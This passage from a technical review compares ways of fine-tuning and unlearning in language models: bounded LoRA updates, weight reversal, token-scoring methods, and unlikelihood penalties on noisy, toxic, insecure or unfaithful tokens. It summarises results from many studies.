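with ω (omega) set to 100, so no weight can move by more than 1. The table compares this with other functions on the 10% TOFU task, where the Phi-1.5 model had a utility of 0.52 before unlearning.

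| Function applied to AB | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | 0.28 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| ReLU, which has no upper limit | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| Clipping at ±1.5 | 0.35 | 0.018 |
| Sigmoid | 0.47 | 0.025 |
| Tanh | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Sine | 0.52 | 0.943 |

Smooth, bounded functions have higher utility scores, and five repeated runs with the sine again gave a utility of 0.52. The forget quality scores are less reliable. The same five runs averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.02, well below the 0.94 in the table, and another table in the paper gives tanh a forget quality of 0.34 instead of 0.024.

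The bound alone can't explain the gains, because clipping also bounds the weights and did much worse. The paper attributes this to abrupt changes in the gradient at the limits. A change of 1 is also enormous for a typical weight. The method takes extra computation too, because it applies the sine to every entry of the full matrix, and one feedforward matrix in a 7-billion-parameter model has about 45 million entries.

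Ordinary LoRA protects less reliably. It helped BLADE greatly, but in *Stable Forgetting* the model trained with a retain loss kept less utility with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

Early stopping also keeps the model near its starting point. According to *Stable Forgetting*, gradient ascent reached its published TOFU scores only by stopping early and choosing the best checkpoint, so those scores make it look more stable than it is. Ishida and colleagues add that the best stopping point depends on chance, such as the order of the batches, and may not suit the next run. When λ rises during training, a run stopped halfway gets half of the planned penalty but three quarters of the planned learning.

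### Memorising first and then reversing

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, propose avoiding ascent altogether. Four of them also worked on the active-forgetting paper. Their method first trains the model further on the text to be forgotten, in the ordinary way, with a KL term to keep its other predictions unchanged. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

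new weights = original + α × (original − memorised).

Training uses the ordinary loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model learns, and this limits the distance between the two sets of weights. The number α (alpha) multiplies that fixed distance to set how far the weights move.

Without the KL term, a single small step of the method is the same as a step of gradient ascent, since reversing a descent step gives an ascent step. The two methods differ only over many steps. Huang and colleagues prove that the memorising run converges without collapse, under standard assumptions about the loss. The proof doesn't cover the reversed model, which is never tested during training. They justify the reversal by arguing that a large model behaves almost linearly near its current weights, so a large α is risky because it can move the weights too far for that approximation to hold.

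Their TOFU results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model show a best value in the middle of the range:

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap with retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.635 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.014 | 0.633 | 0.90 |
| Reversal, α = 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.631 | 0.98 |
| Reversal, α = 2 | 0.026 | 0.641 | 0.97 |
| Reversal, α = 4 | 0.063 | 0.650 | 0.97 |
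| Reversal, α = 8 | 0.032 | 0.642 | 0.90 |

At α = 4, the method just passes the 0.05 threshold for meaningful forgetting and damages the retained answers much less than ascent does. But ascent barely reduced utility in this comparison, so the results don't show how the reversal performs under conditions that make ascent collapse.

For noisy tokens, a developer could train one copy of the model on the positive tokens and another on the negative ones, then subtract α times the second copy's parameter changes from the first's. The developer could then try many values of α without retraining. However, the two sets of changes might interfere. A model that memorises "Sydney" also learns that a city name belongs there, and the subtraction would partly undo that too.

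### A procedure for choosing and monitoring the penalty

The note after each step gives its basis.

1. Train once with λ = 0 on the marked data, and record the loss on held-out good text from the task and from general sources. (Experiment: ignoring noisy tokens beat standard SFT on average in every model that Taheri and colleagues tested.)
2. Choose the weight w of one negative token relative to a positive one, and set the final λ to w(1 − ρ)/ρ. A w between 0.35 and 0.6 is a reasonable start. (Experiment for this range, but only with one model at ρ = 0.7. Applying it to other values of ρ is reasoning.)
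3. Raise λ from zero while the learning rate falls, and go through the data once. (Experiment for the combination. That a rising λ beats a constant one with the same total penalty is still a guess.)
4. Stop penalising a token once its loss is slightly above its loss under the reference model. (Reasoning, with indirect support from clamped entropy.)
5. Every hundred steps or so, measure the held-out losses and the mean loss on the negative tokens. If a held-out loss rises above that of the first run at the same step, return to the last good checkpoint and halve λ. (Experiment for watching more than the training objective. The halving is a rule of thumb.)
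6. Compare the best settings with the first run on data not used for tuning, with several random seeds and a separate score for each ability. Keep λ = 0 if the gain is no larger than the spread between seeds. (Experiment for the separate scores, since arithmetic fell while the average held steady. The rule for keeping λ = 0 is reasoning.)

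## How are noisy tokens identified, and what does a wrong mark cost?

A well-chosen λ helps little if the penalty falls on the wrong tokens. Researchers designed nearly all existing automatic scores to choose which tokens to ignore, and a score accurate enough for that may be too crude to choose which tokens to penalise.

### The loss gap to a reference model

The most common score goes back to *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), a method for continued pretraining. Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on a small, carefully chosen data set and gave each token the score

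excess loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model.

The model then trained only on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest scores. The program kept recalculating the scores, so a token dropped out once the model had learned it. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same web pages. Part of that gain may come from the reference model's half a billion curated tokens, which the ordinary run never used.

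Lin and colleagues had first followed the losses of about 320,000 tokens during ordinary training:

| Loss during training | Share of tokens | Likely excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% | near zero |
| Falls | 26% | high |
| Rises | 12% | negative |
| High throughout | 11% | near zero |

A score near zero can therefore mean that the model has already mastered the token or that no model can predict it. The difference hardly matters when such tokens are ignored, since the model would learn little from either kind, but it matters a great deal when they are penalised. Active forgetting penalises the lowest-scoring 30% or so of tokens. If the shares in the table carried over to fine-tuning, tokens with rising losses would make up 12 of those 30 percentage points, and tokens near zero would make up the other 18. About four fifths of the tokens near zero would be already mastered,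 so roughly half of all penalised tokens would be ones the model predicts well. Penalising them would do most harm with the unlikelihood loss, which pushes hardest on confident predictions.

Pang and colleagues applied the loss gap to fine-tuning. Like Taheri and colleagues, they computed it with the base model before fine-tuning instead of the model in training. They kept the top 60% of tokens and ignored the rest. In their "self-evolving" variant, they split 50,000 examples into five parts and trained normally on the first. They used the resulting model to score the tokens in the second part, trained it on the best ones, then used it to score the third part, and so on. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

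| Tokens used | LLaMA, 3B | LLaMA, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.87 | 56.70 | 54.12 |
| Random 60% | 49.43 | 56.57 | 53.64 |
| Top 60% of each response | 51.46 | 58.55 | 53.60 |
| Top 60% of the whole data set | 51.98 | 58.90 | 55.20 |
| Self-evolving | 53.00 | 59.20 | 55.00 |

Ranking tokens across the whole data set works better than ranking them within each response, presumably because a poor response may contain nothing worth keeping. For the smallest model, two thirds of the self-evolving method's gain comes from TruthfulQA and TydiQA, which are also among the tests where active forgetting gained most.

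In the row for random tokens, ignoring 40% of the tokens lowered the score by less than half a point, so wrongly ignoring a good token does little harm. The true harm is somewhat greater than the table suggests, because the random 40% also included noise, but it is clearly small.

This is less than Pang and colleagues' theory would predict. They derive an upper limit on the model's error that grows with the share of wrong marks, where dropping a good token counts as much as keeping a bad one. If 20% of the tokens are bad, training on everything makes 20% of the marks wrong. Dropping 40% of the tokens at random makes 44% wrong, because 12% are bad tokens kept and 32% are good tokens dropped. The limit on the error rises by about 24 percentage points, yet the benchmark scores barely moved.

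A stronger reference model can give worse results. When Pang and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much more capable model, to choose tokens for the 3-billion-parameter model, the TydiQA score was 39.17. It was 52.60 with the usual reference model, a copy of the small model trained on 10,000 of the examples. They suspect that the larger model, though better overall, is no better on the kind of text in the training data. If so, a token's score reflects how closely it matches what the reference model tends to predict at least as much as whether it is correct.

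They also know of no practical way to estimate what share of tokens is noise, so the cut-off has to be set by trial and error.

*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also scores tokens, but without a separate reference model. It compares the model in training with an earlier version of itself and keeps tokens whose loss has fallen. At the start the two versions are identical, so the comparison can't distinguish between tokens. The method therefore averages it with a second score, the share of a response token's attention that goes to the prompt, which can keep a token that matters to the task even if its loss stays high. The combination improved results by up to 4.3% over training on all tokens. Using the comparison to decide which tokens to penalise would be risky, because a wrong mark could reinforce itself. Penalising a good token raises its loss and that of similar tokens, which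 lowers their scores and makes them more likely to be penalised again.

### Attention, novelty, relevance and entropy

*Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* replaces the single score with three. The first is how much attention the base model gives the token. The second is novelty, which a token lacks if the base model gives it a probability above 95%. The third is relevance, measured by the distance between the token's embedding (the list of numbers the model uses to represent it) and the average embedding for the task. A token counts as noise if it fails any of the three tests. Ignoring these tokens improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by up to 13.3% in mathematics and 13.7% in medicine.

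The filter would probably keep "Sydney" in the Australian example. At a probability of 0.20 the token is novel, and its relevance score doesn't depend on context, so it is the same in a true sentence as in a false one. But the filter marks a correct and predictable word such as "of" as noise once its probability passes 95%. Ignoring such words does no harm, but penalising all of them would damage the model's grammar.

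Penalising every token that any one score rejects is also a mistake. Suppose each of three scores wrongly rejects 10% of the good tokens, independently of the others. Then about 27% of the good tokens are rejected by at least one score, but only 0.1% by all three. A developer would do better to penalise only the tokens that several scores reject, although this still won't catch false statements if none of the scores measures truth.

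Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, leave out two kinds of token: those where the model's prediction has high entropy, and those where it has moved far from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. They aim to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which needs varied attempts to learn from. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 mathematical solutions and gave it 32 attempts at each test problem. It solved 68.4% of the problems at least once, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With a single attempt the difference was only 0.7 points, so the method mainly preserves variety.

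Neither of these scores depends on the token in the training text. After "The capital of Australia is", the entropy is the same whether the next word in the data is "Sydney" or "Canberra". The method can find positions where imitation is risky, but it can't identify which tokens at those positions are wrong.

### Why is a low probability ambiguous?

A token can be unlikely because it is an error or because it teaches the model something it doesn't yet know, which fine-tuning is supposed to do. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* distinguishes a gap in the model's knowledge from a conflict between the data and something the model already knows well. The token loss produces a large gradient in both cases.

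The paper tests giving unlikely tokens less weight in training. One variant multiplies each token's contribution to the update by its probability p, so a token with a probability of 0.01 has a hundredth of its usual influence. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on a subject it was already strong in, one it was moderately good at, and one that was almost new to it.

| Task | Untrained | Ordinary loss | Push multiplied by p | Adaptive weight |
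|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Medicine (accuracy) | 22.8 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.0 |
| Character-art puzzles (similarity to the answer) | 30.2 | 33.4 | 14.3 | 46.3 |

In mathematics, giving less weight to unlikely tokens helped, which suggests that many of them were noise or interchangeable wording. In the puzzles, it left the model worse than before training, because almost everything worth learning was unlikely. Treating unlikely tokens as noise can therefore work for one data set and fail badly for another. The model's low starting accuracy in mathematics is consistent with the label "already knew well", because fine-tuning also teaches the model how to set out an answer.

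The adaptive weight in the last column tries to separate the two cases by how concentrated the whole prediction is. It multiplies the push by p^α, where α is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. This sum is near 0 when the model is unsure and near 1 when it is confident. Three invented predictions show how the weight behaves:

| Token in the data | Rest of the prediction | α | Weight |
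|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar name, 0.20 | eighty tokens at 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| "Sydney" (false), 0.20 | "Canberra" 0.60, twenty tokens at 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| "Canberra" (true), 0.05 | "Sydney" 0.90, five tokens at 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The weight correctly treats the unfamiliar name as something to learn and reduces the influence of the false "Sydney". But when the model assigns high probability to the wrong answer, the weight reduces the influence of the true "Canberra" far more. That correction may be the most valuable token in the response, and the model's probabilities can't distinguish it from an error in the data.

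A reference model helps only if the set-aside data contain related evidence. If those data don't mention Australia, the reference model also gives "Canberra" a probability of about 0.05, so the token's score is close to zero. A true fact that appears only once then scores much like an isolated mistake. Ignoring the token leaves the model with its old misconception, and penalising it would strengthen that misconception.

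### The arithmetic of a wrong mark

Let w be the weight of one negative token relative to a positive one. Ignoring a good token by mistake changes its weight from +1 to 0, and penalising it by mistake changes the weight to −w. At the end of a run with 70% positive tokens and λ = 0.25, w is 0.58, so penalising a good token moves its weight 1.58 times as far as ignoring it. The difference between the two mistakes' effects on the outcome can be much larger.

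Suppose a good token follows one exact context n times in the data, and the score wrongly marks a share f of these occurrences as negative. The total weight on the token is

n × [(1 − f) − w × f].

As shown earlier, the token has a stable probability above zero only if this total is positive, which requires

f < 1 / (1 + w).

The limit is 63% with w = 0.58, 50% with w = 1, and 31% with w = 2.25, which is the value of w for 90% positive tokens at the same λ.

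Ignoring has no such limit below 100%. Suppose the good token makes up 80% of the occurrences in this context, and other good tokens, all correctly marked, make up the remaining 20%. The table gives the probability at which the first token settles under each treatment.

| Share of its occurrences marked negative | If ignored | If penalised, w = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
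| 30% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.55 | falls towards 0 |

A few wrong marks do about equally little harm whether the marked tokens are discarded or penalised. Penalising becomes much worse than discarding at around half, and past the limit the model unlearns the token altogether. This is consistent with the experiments, in which discarding tokens at random barely mattered but penalising 60% of all tokens did serious damage.

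Real text doesn't follow this calculation closely, because long contexts rarely repeat. If a good token occurs once in its exact context and is marked negative, its share of wrong marks is 100%, which is past any limit. Only positive tokens in similar contexts can offset the penalty, through the shared parameters. The outcome therefore depends on the share of wrong marks among similar contexts, which can't be calculated exactly because "similar" has no exact definition.

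Wrong marks also tend to cluster, because the score depends on the token and its context, so similar tokens usually get similar scores. Suppose only 5% of all good tokens are wrongly marked, but most of these are foreign surnames or chemical formulas. The share within that group could easily pass 63%, and the model would get worse at names or chemistry while its average performance looked fine. A developer can check for this by sampling negative tokens of each kind and counting how many are correct.

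### Which tokens deserve a penalty in unlearning?

Unlearning researchers face a related problem, because a passage to be forgotten contains a few words that carry the unwanted knowledge and many common ones. In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) find the words that carry the knowledge by comparing two helper models, one trained on all the data and one trained without the passages to be forgotten. If the two models give a token clearly different probabilities, the method penalises it and the two tokens on either side.

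On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the model scored 0.48 on knowledge about the authors it was supposed to remember when trained with this selective penalty, and 0.39 when the same loss covered every token. Forgetting was almost equally complete in both cases. The helper models can be small, since simple ones that count three-word sequences gave a score of 0.44.

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, weight the penalty by entropy instead. They reason that a name could usually have been a different name, while a word such as "the" has few alternatives. They used AUC to compare several scores against labels showing which words in the TOFU answers carry the information. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random informative token above a random structural one, so guessing gives 0.5. Entropy's AUC was at least 0.06 higher than that of every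 other score, including those based on the probability of the token in the text.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, found a smaller advantage for entropy. With a different set of labels, entropy reached 0.67 to 0.68, about the same as selecting nouns. Their own method trains a small scorer that uses the model's internal signals to pick tokens the model can forget without getting worse on the data to keep. It reached 0.75, which means the scorer still ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order.

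Their most important experiment used perfect labels. They scored each result by how much the model forgot minus how much it lost of the knowledge it was meant to keep, with a maximum score of 100. They ran each setting once, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Marks | Subtracted loss | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 39.5 | 86.2 |
| Learned by the scorer | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| None, every token penalised | – | 41.5 |

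The saturated loss is p^β × log p, where β is a positive number. It resembles the weighted gradient ascent described earlier, but training differentiates the whole product, which has its minimum at p = e^(−1/β). With β = 1/3, the penalty pushes the token's probability down to about 5% and no further. Penalising every token with this loss worked slightly better than penalising exactly the right tokens with the subtracted loss. Accurate marks therefore do not make up for an unbounded penalty, and wrong marks do less damage when the penalty is bounded. With a further change to the loss, training with the learned marks scored 78.1.

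These scores can't simply be reused to identify noisy tokens. Unlearning targets informative words whether or not they are true, but in fine-tuning those are usually the words most worth learning. A penalty weighted by entropy would be as large for "Canberra" in a correct response as for "Sydney" in a false one. The finding about the loss should carry over more easily, because it concerns what happens after the tokens are marked.

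### Do all-or-nothing marks tolerate errors better?

Shen and colleagues argue that a method should simply keep or drop each token, rather than weight it, unless its scores are very good. Graded weights can in principle do better, because they can emphasise rare and important tokens and push the model away from harmful ones. But they also carry scoring errors into training. If each token's loss is multiplied by its score, a score ten times too high gives the token ten times too much influence. With a threshold, the same error has no effect as long as the score stays on the correct side.

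The argument is sound for large errors but weaker for small ones near the threshold, where a tiny change in the score switches a token from fully kept to fully dropped but would hardly change a graded weight. Shen and colleagues support the argument with reasoning but no experiment, and the adaptive weight in the puzzle results shows that a graded weight can beat uniform training by a wide margin.

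Active forgetting uses a threshold but gives the tokens below it a negative weight, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side. An error near the threshold changes a token's weight by 1 + w instead of 1. A developer can reduce the effect of such errors by ignoring a zone of tokens between those kept and those penalised, as Han and colleagues did when they left uncertain images out of both groups. A good token is then penalised only if it is misjudged by at least the full width of the zone. Taheri and colleagues ran a test that penalised only some negative tokens, but it doesn't settle whether such a zone helps, because the penalty per token probably changed too.

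A wider zone can't correct an error that the model and its reference copy share. Shen and colleagues compare relying on a model's own signals to the blind leading the blind, because a confident falsehood looks like knowledge in those signals. If both models have wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the score can mark "Sydney" as positive and "Canberra" as negative, however strict the threshold. Only information from outside the models, such as a fact-checker's labels, can reverse those marks.

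## Does penalising known harmful tokens work better than leaving them out?

When a classifier, a code checker or a human editor marks the harmful tokens, the selection doesn't depend on the model's own blind spots, so researchers can judge the penalty itself with more confidence. Penalising the marked text then usually suppresses it more than leaving it out does. The extra benefit ranges from large to negligible, and penalising whole sentences can damage the good text around them.

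### Names and toxic sentences

The cleanest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues' study of high-risk data. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model for three epochs on TOFU answers about invented authors, and marked every author's name as negative because they wanted the model to learn facts about the authors without naming them. They applied no loss to the names in one version and the unlikelihood loss in the other, with the same weight as an ordinary token.

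| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| All tokens | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names ignored | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The penalty removed more than half of the names that remained when training only ignored them, and it didn't reduce accuracy. But ignoring the names was enough to remove most of them, even though the untrained model often copied names from the questions. The rule for a single context suggests why ignoring them worked so well. Wang and colleagues trained on the answers without the questions, so every answer starts from the same context. Suppose 60 of 100 answers open with a name and 40 with words such as "She" or "As". If the names have no loss, only the 40 count, and the best fit gives their opening words all the probability. Ignoring a token can therefore suppress it strongly when good alternatives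 often appear in the same place.

The results were less favourable to the penalty in continued pretraining on toxic text. Wang and colleagues mixed about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents into 4 billion tokens of training text, and scored each sentence with a classifier. In one setup, they ignored every sentence that was possibly or definitely toxic. In another, they penalised only sentences scoring above 0.99, because also penalising the doubtful ones slightly degraded the model. The penalised model therefore learned the doubtful sentences in the ordinary way, which makes the comparison not quite fair to the penalty.

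The model that ignored toxic tokens and the one that penalised them both recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on all the text, and both produced less toxic text. Their perplexity on general text was the same. On harmless Reddit text, perplexity was higher with the penalty (17.91) than with ignoring (17.14), although the penalised sentences made up less than 1% of the training data. Toxic sentences consist largely of ordinary words, and the penalty makes those less likely too, as He and Glass found with abusive sentences. In shorter runs with up to 320 million toxic tokens, ignoring also worked better as the amount of toxic text grew.

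### Insecure code

Language models often write code with security holes because their training data contain many. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024) presents SafeCoder, a method that uses security fixes to mark harmful tokens. The researchers narrowed down 145 million code changes on GitHub by keyword, then kept only those where CodeQL, a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, found a problem before the change and none after it. Adding an older collection brought the total to 1,268 examples.

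A text comparison marks the tokens that differ between the insecure and secure versions of a program, about 9% of all tokens in the newly collected data. In one pair, the insecure version creates a 1024-bit encryption key and the secure version creates a 2048-bit key. The model learns the secure version's changed tokens through the ordinary loss, while the unlikelihood loss penalises the insecure version's changed tokens with equal weight. He and colleagues mix these examples with ordinary instruction data.

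They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Security is the percentage of generated programs in which CodeQL finds no vulnerability of the tested kind, and HumanEval tests whether programs work.

| Training | StarCoder-1B, security | StarCoder-1B, HumanEval | Phi-2, security | Phi-2, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction data | 62.9 | 20.4 | 69.9 | 48.3 |
| With secure versions only | 87.0 | 19.3 | 79.0 | 46.7 |
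| With penalty on insecure versions | 92.1 | 19.4 | 90.9 | 46.1 |
| With penalty, but on all tokens | 79.9 | 20.1 | 80.3 | 47.1 |

The penalty added 5.1 points of security for StarCoder and 11.9 for Phi-2. (The paper's text gives 10.6 for Phi-2, but that is the drop from removing the marks.) The penalty barely changed HumanEval scores. Across all six models, SafeCoder lowered HumanEval scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points compared with ordinary instruction tuning, but the table suggests most of that drop comes from the security examples rather than the penalty.

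These pairs suit a penalty well because the data contain the right answer at the same position, unlike in the "Sydney" example. Suppose the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.70 and "2048" a probability of 0.20, and each number is one token. Training on the secure version pushes the logit of "1024" down by 0.70 and that of "2048" up by 0.80. The penalty pushes "1024" down by another 0.70 and "2048" up by another 0.47, so both losses make the correct number more likely.

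The last row of the table shows what happens without token-level marks. The ordinary loss then covers the whole secure program and the penalty covers the whole insecure one, so most tokens are subject to both. For a token that appears in both versions after identical text, the combined loss is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so training would make the model less confident in good code. The HumanEval scores held up, presumably because the ordinary instruction data counteracted this, but much of the gain in security disappeared, and StarCoder did worse than with no penalty.

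CodeQL both selected the training examples and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy CodeQL. SafeCoder clearly helped only one of four models on kinds of vulnerability absent from the training data. The SafeCoder paper doesn't report collapse, and gradients were clipped at 1 during training. Security varied between training runs with different random seeds, and repeating examples of rare vulnerabilities reduced this variation.

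### Invented claims in summaries

Summaries are closer to the "Sydney" example, because a false claim is often part of an otherwise accurate sentence. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o mark the phrases that the source did not support. Of the 111,897 summaries, 43% contained at least one such phrase.

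The baseline was trained only on the faithful summaries. Other versions also penalised the marked phrases, weighting the loss on each marked token by ε (epsilon) and on each token of a faithful summary by 1 − ε. A third approach, task vector negation, added the changes to the model's weights learned from faithful summaries and subtracted those learned from unfaithful ones. The table shows GPT-4o's faithfulness scores, out of 5, averaged over the three data sets.

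| Training | Llama, 1B | SmolLM2, 1.7B | OLMo 2, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.02 | 4.15 | 4.52 | 4.63 |
| Subtracted loss, ε = 0.01 | 4.03 | 4.17 | 4.55 | 4.67 |
| Unlikelihood loss, ε = 0.5 | 4.19 | 4.34 | 4.68 | 4.75 |
| Task vector negation, ε = 0.3 | 3.95 | 4.25 | 4.66 | 4.74 |

The unlikelihood loss raised the score by 0.16 on average and the subtracted loss by 0.03. The two losses differed more in stability. The subtracted loss worked only at a weight of about 0.01, and at larger weights the model eventually lost the ability to write coherent text. The unlikelihood loss still helped at ε = 0.7, where a marked token counts more than twice as much as a token in a faithful summary.

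GPT-4o both marked the phrases and graded the results, so the models may have learned GPT-4o's particular standard of faithfulness. But a separate measure, AlignScore, also improved with the unlikelihood loss for every model and data set. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check the accuracy of the marks. They also didn't measure how the penalty affected abilities other than summarising.

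The baseline also discarded every unfaithful summary entirely, even though 57% to 92% of the tokens in these summaries were unmarked, depending on the model and data set. Training on those tokens and ignoring only the marked phrases might have given part of the same gain without any penalty.

Human editors can supply similar marks as part of their normal work. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, used notes that a model wrote from doctor-patient conversations and that clinicians or scribes then corrected. Their method, SALT, aligns the two versions word by word. It applies the unlikelihood loss to words the editor deleted or changed and the ordinary loss to words the editor kept or added. (One printed formula applies the unlikelihood loss to the added words, but this contradicts the stated aim and is probably a mistake.) They report that SALT steadily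 improved summaries from both small and large T5 models and did better than DPO on the same edits.

However, edits are an imperfect guide to which tokens are harmful. In an example from the paper, an editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". SALT penalises "takes", "one" and "daily", which is reasonable because the edit changes the meaning, but it would also penalise a word that an editor replaced only for style. In another example, the editor changes "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain". The original note was badly misleading, but the editor deleted nothing, so there is no token to penalise, and the model can correct the omission only by learning the added word.

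Yao and colleagues also treated existing human-written summaries as if they were edits, to save the cost of collecting real ones. This probably marks more tokens wrongly, since two people can describe the same consultation correctly in different words. Training on the real edits also risked making the model forget its earlier task, so they mixed in some of the original training data.

### Keeping unwanted text out from the start

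During pretraining, a model has not yet learned the unwanted behaviour, so leaving the text out can prevent it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They tried to stop the models from producing toxic language, personal information and Python code that breaks the usual style rules. Filtering dropped documents with poor scores and repeated the rest to fill the same token budget. The penalty applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of a bad sentence or line, with a weight of 1 for toxicity and personal information and 0.01 for code. A third method, conditional training, put a "good" or "bad" label before each segment during training and gave the model the "good" label when generating text.

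In ordinary use, filtering reduced all three kinds of unwanted text more than the penalty did. The penalty worked best on toxicity. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies, the penalised model resisted better than any other. It was the least resistant model on personal information, perhaps because any particular name or number is already unlikely, and the unlikelihood loss has little effect on unlikely tokens. The penalty's weak effect on code style may be due to its small weight.

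The downside also depended on the task. The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Unlikelihood penalty | 68.8 | 72.9 |

The toxicity model trained with the penalty was also very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. The threshold for marking sentences as toxic may be to blame. Korbak and colleagues list it as 0.00078, apparently on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, while text from the ordinary model averaged 0.0141. The penalty would then have covered many sentences that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. Wang and colleagues, using a different classifier, penalised only sentences above 0.99. Text from the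 penalised models was slightly more repetitive, but none of the methods caused a collapse.

Conditional training gave the best overall balance, and it worked better when used from the start than when added later. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 when Korbak and colleagues used the labels throughout training, 0.0018 when they introduced them halfway through, and 0.0023 when they introduced them for the last tenth.

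Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving related subjects such as biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. Both versions of the method ignored these tokens in the loss, but one left them in the text while the other replaced them with a placeholder.

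With token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than usual on biology, but no lower in other subjects.

Ignoring the tokens left them visible to the model, which made the knowledge easier to restore. Restoring it by fine-tuning on medical text took about four times as many training tokens after replacement as after ignoring. It took three times as many after ignoring as after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal signals on the unwanted subject. A model that reads medical text learns to represent it, even if it never learns to write it. That is a weakness if the aim is to keep knowledge out, but Wang and colleagues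 wanted this effect for toxic language.

When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels that marked tokens as medical or not, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by marking far more tokens as medical, because large models still learned enough from the remaining text, though with some loss of general performance. A developer could hardly do the same with a penalty, which would push the model away from all the harmless tokens that were also marked. Rathi and Radford did not test a penalty, so it is unknown whether adding one would improve on such a thorough filter.

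### Why do the studies disagree?

The table compares the penalty with leaving the bad text out. The weight is that of one penalised token relative to an ordinary one.

| Experiment | What the marks cover | Loss and weight | Training | Result of penalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, names | exact names | unlikelihood, 1 | 3 epochs | better |
| He and colleagues | changed tokens | unlikelihood, 1 | 2 epochs | better |
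| Huang and colleagues | false phrases | unlikelihood, 1 | 1 epoch | better |
| Huang and colleagues | false phrases | subtracted, 0.01 | 1 epoch | barely better |
| Wang and colleagues, toxicity | whole sentences | unlikelihood, 1 | 4 billion tokens | worse on similar harmless text |
| Korbak and colleagues, toxicity | whole sentences | unlikelihood, 1 | 3.3 billion tokens | mixed, with a clear cost |

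The type of loss matters, because Huang and colleagues changed it while keeping the data and the marks the same. The precision of the marks is probably the next most important factor. The penalty worked well on just the words at fault but caused trouble when it covered whole sentences, and He and colleagues lost much of their gain when they removed the token-level marks. The effect of training length is harder to judge, because the two longest runs were also the two with sentence-level marks.

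None of these factors easily explains why Taheri and colleagues gained so much from the subtracted loss. By the end of their runs, a negative token had 0.58 times the weight of a positive one, more than 50 times the weight that worked for Huang and colleagues. Both groups used LoRA and trained for one epoch. The marks from GPT-4o were probably more accurate than those from comparing two small models, so more accurate marks did not make the subtracted loss safe.

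One likely reason is how each study treated the text around the penalised tokens. Huang and colleagues did not train on the correct words of an unfaithful summary, so only other summaries could offset the penalty, whereas Taheri and colleagues trained on the good tokens of the same response. Huang and colleagues also kept the penalty constant instead of raising it gradually. Repeating the summary experiment with an ordinary loss on the unmarked words would test the first explanation.

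## Is it safer to penalise mistakes the model makes itself?

Penalising a mistake is usually safer if the model has just made it. As the model makes the mistake less often, training penalises it less often, whereas training on a fixed dataset keeps penalising the same bad tokens however unlikely they have become. This protection weakens when training reuses old samples, and some models have collapsed even when the samples were fairly fresh.

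### How sampling weakens the penalty

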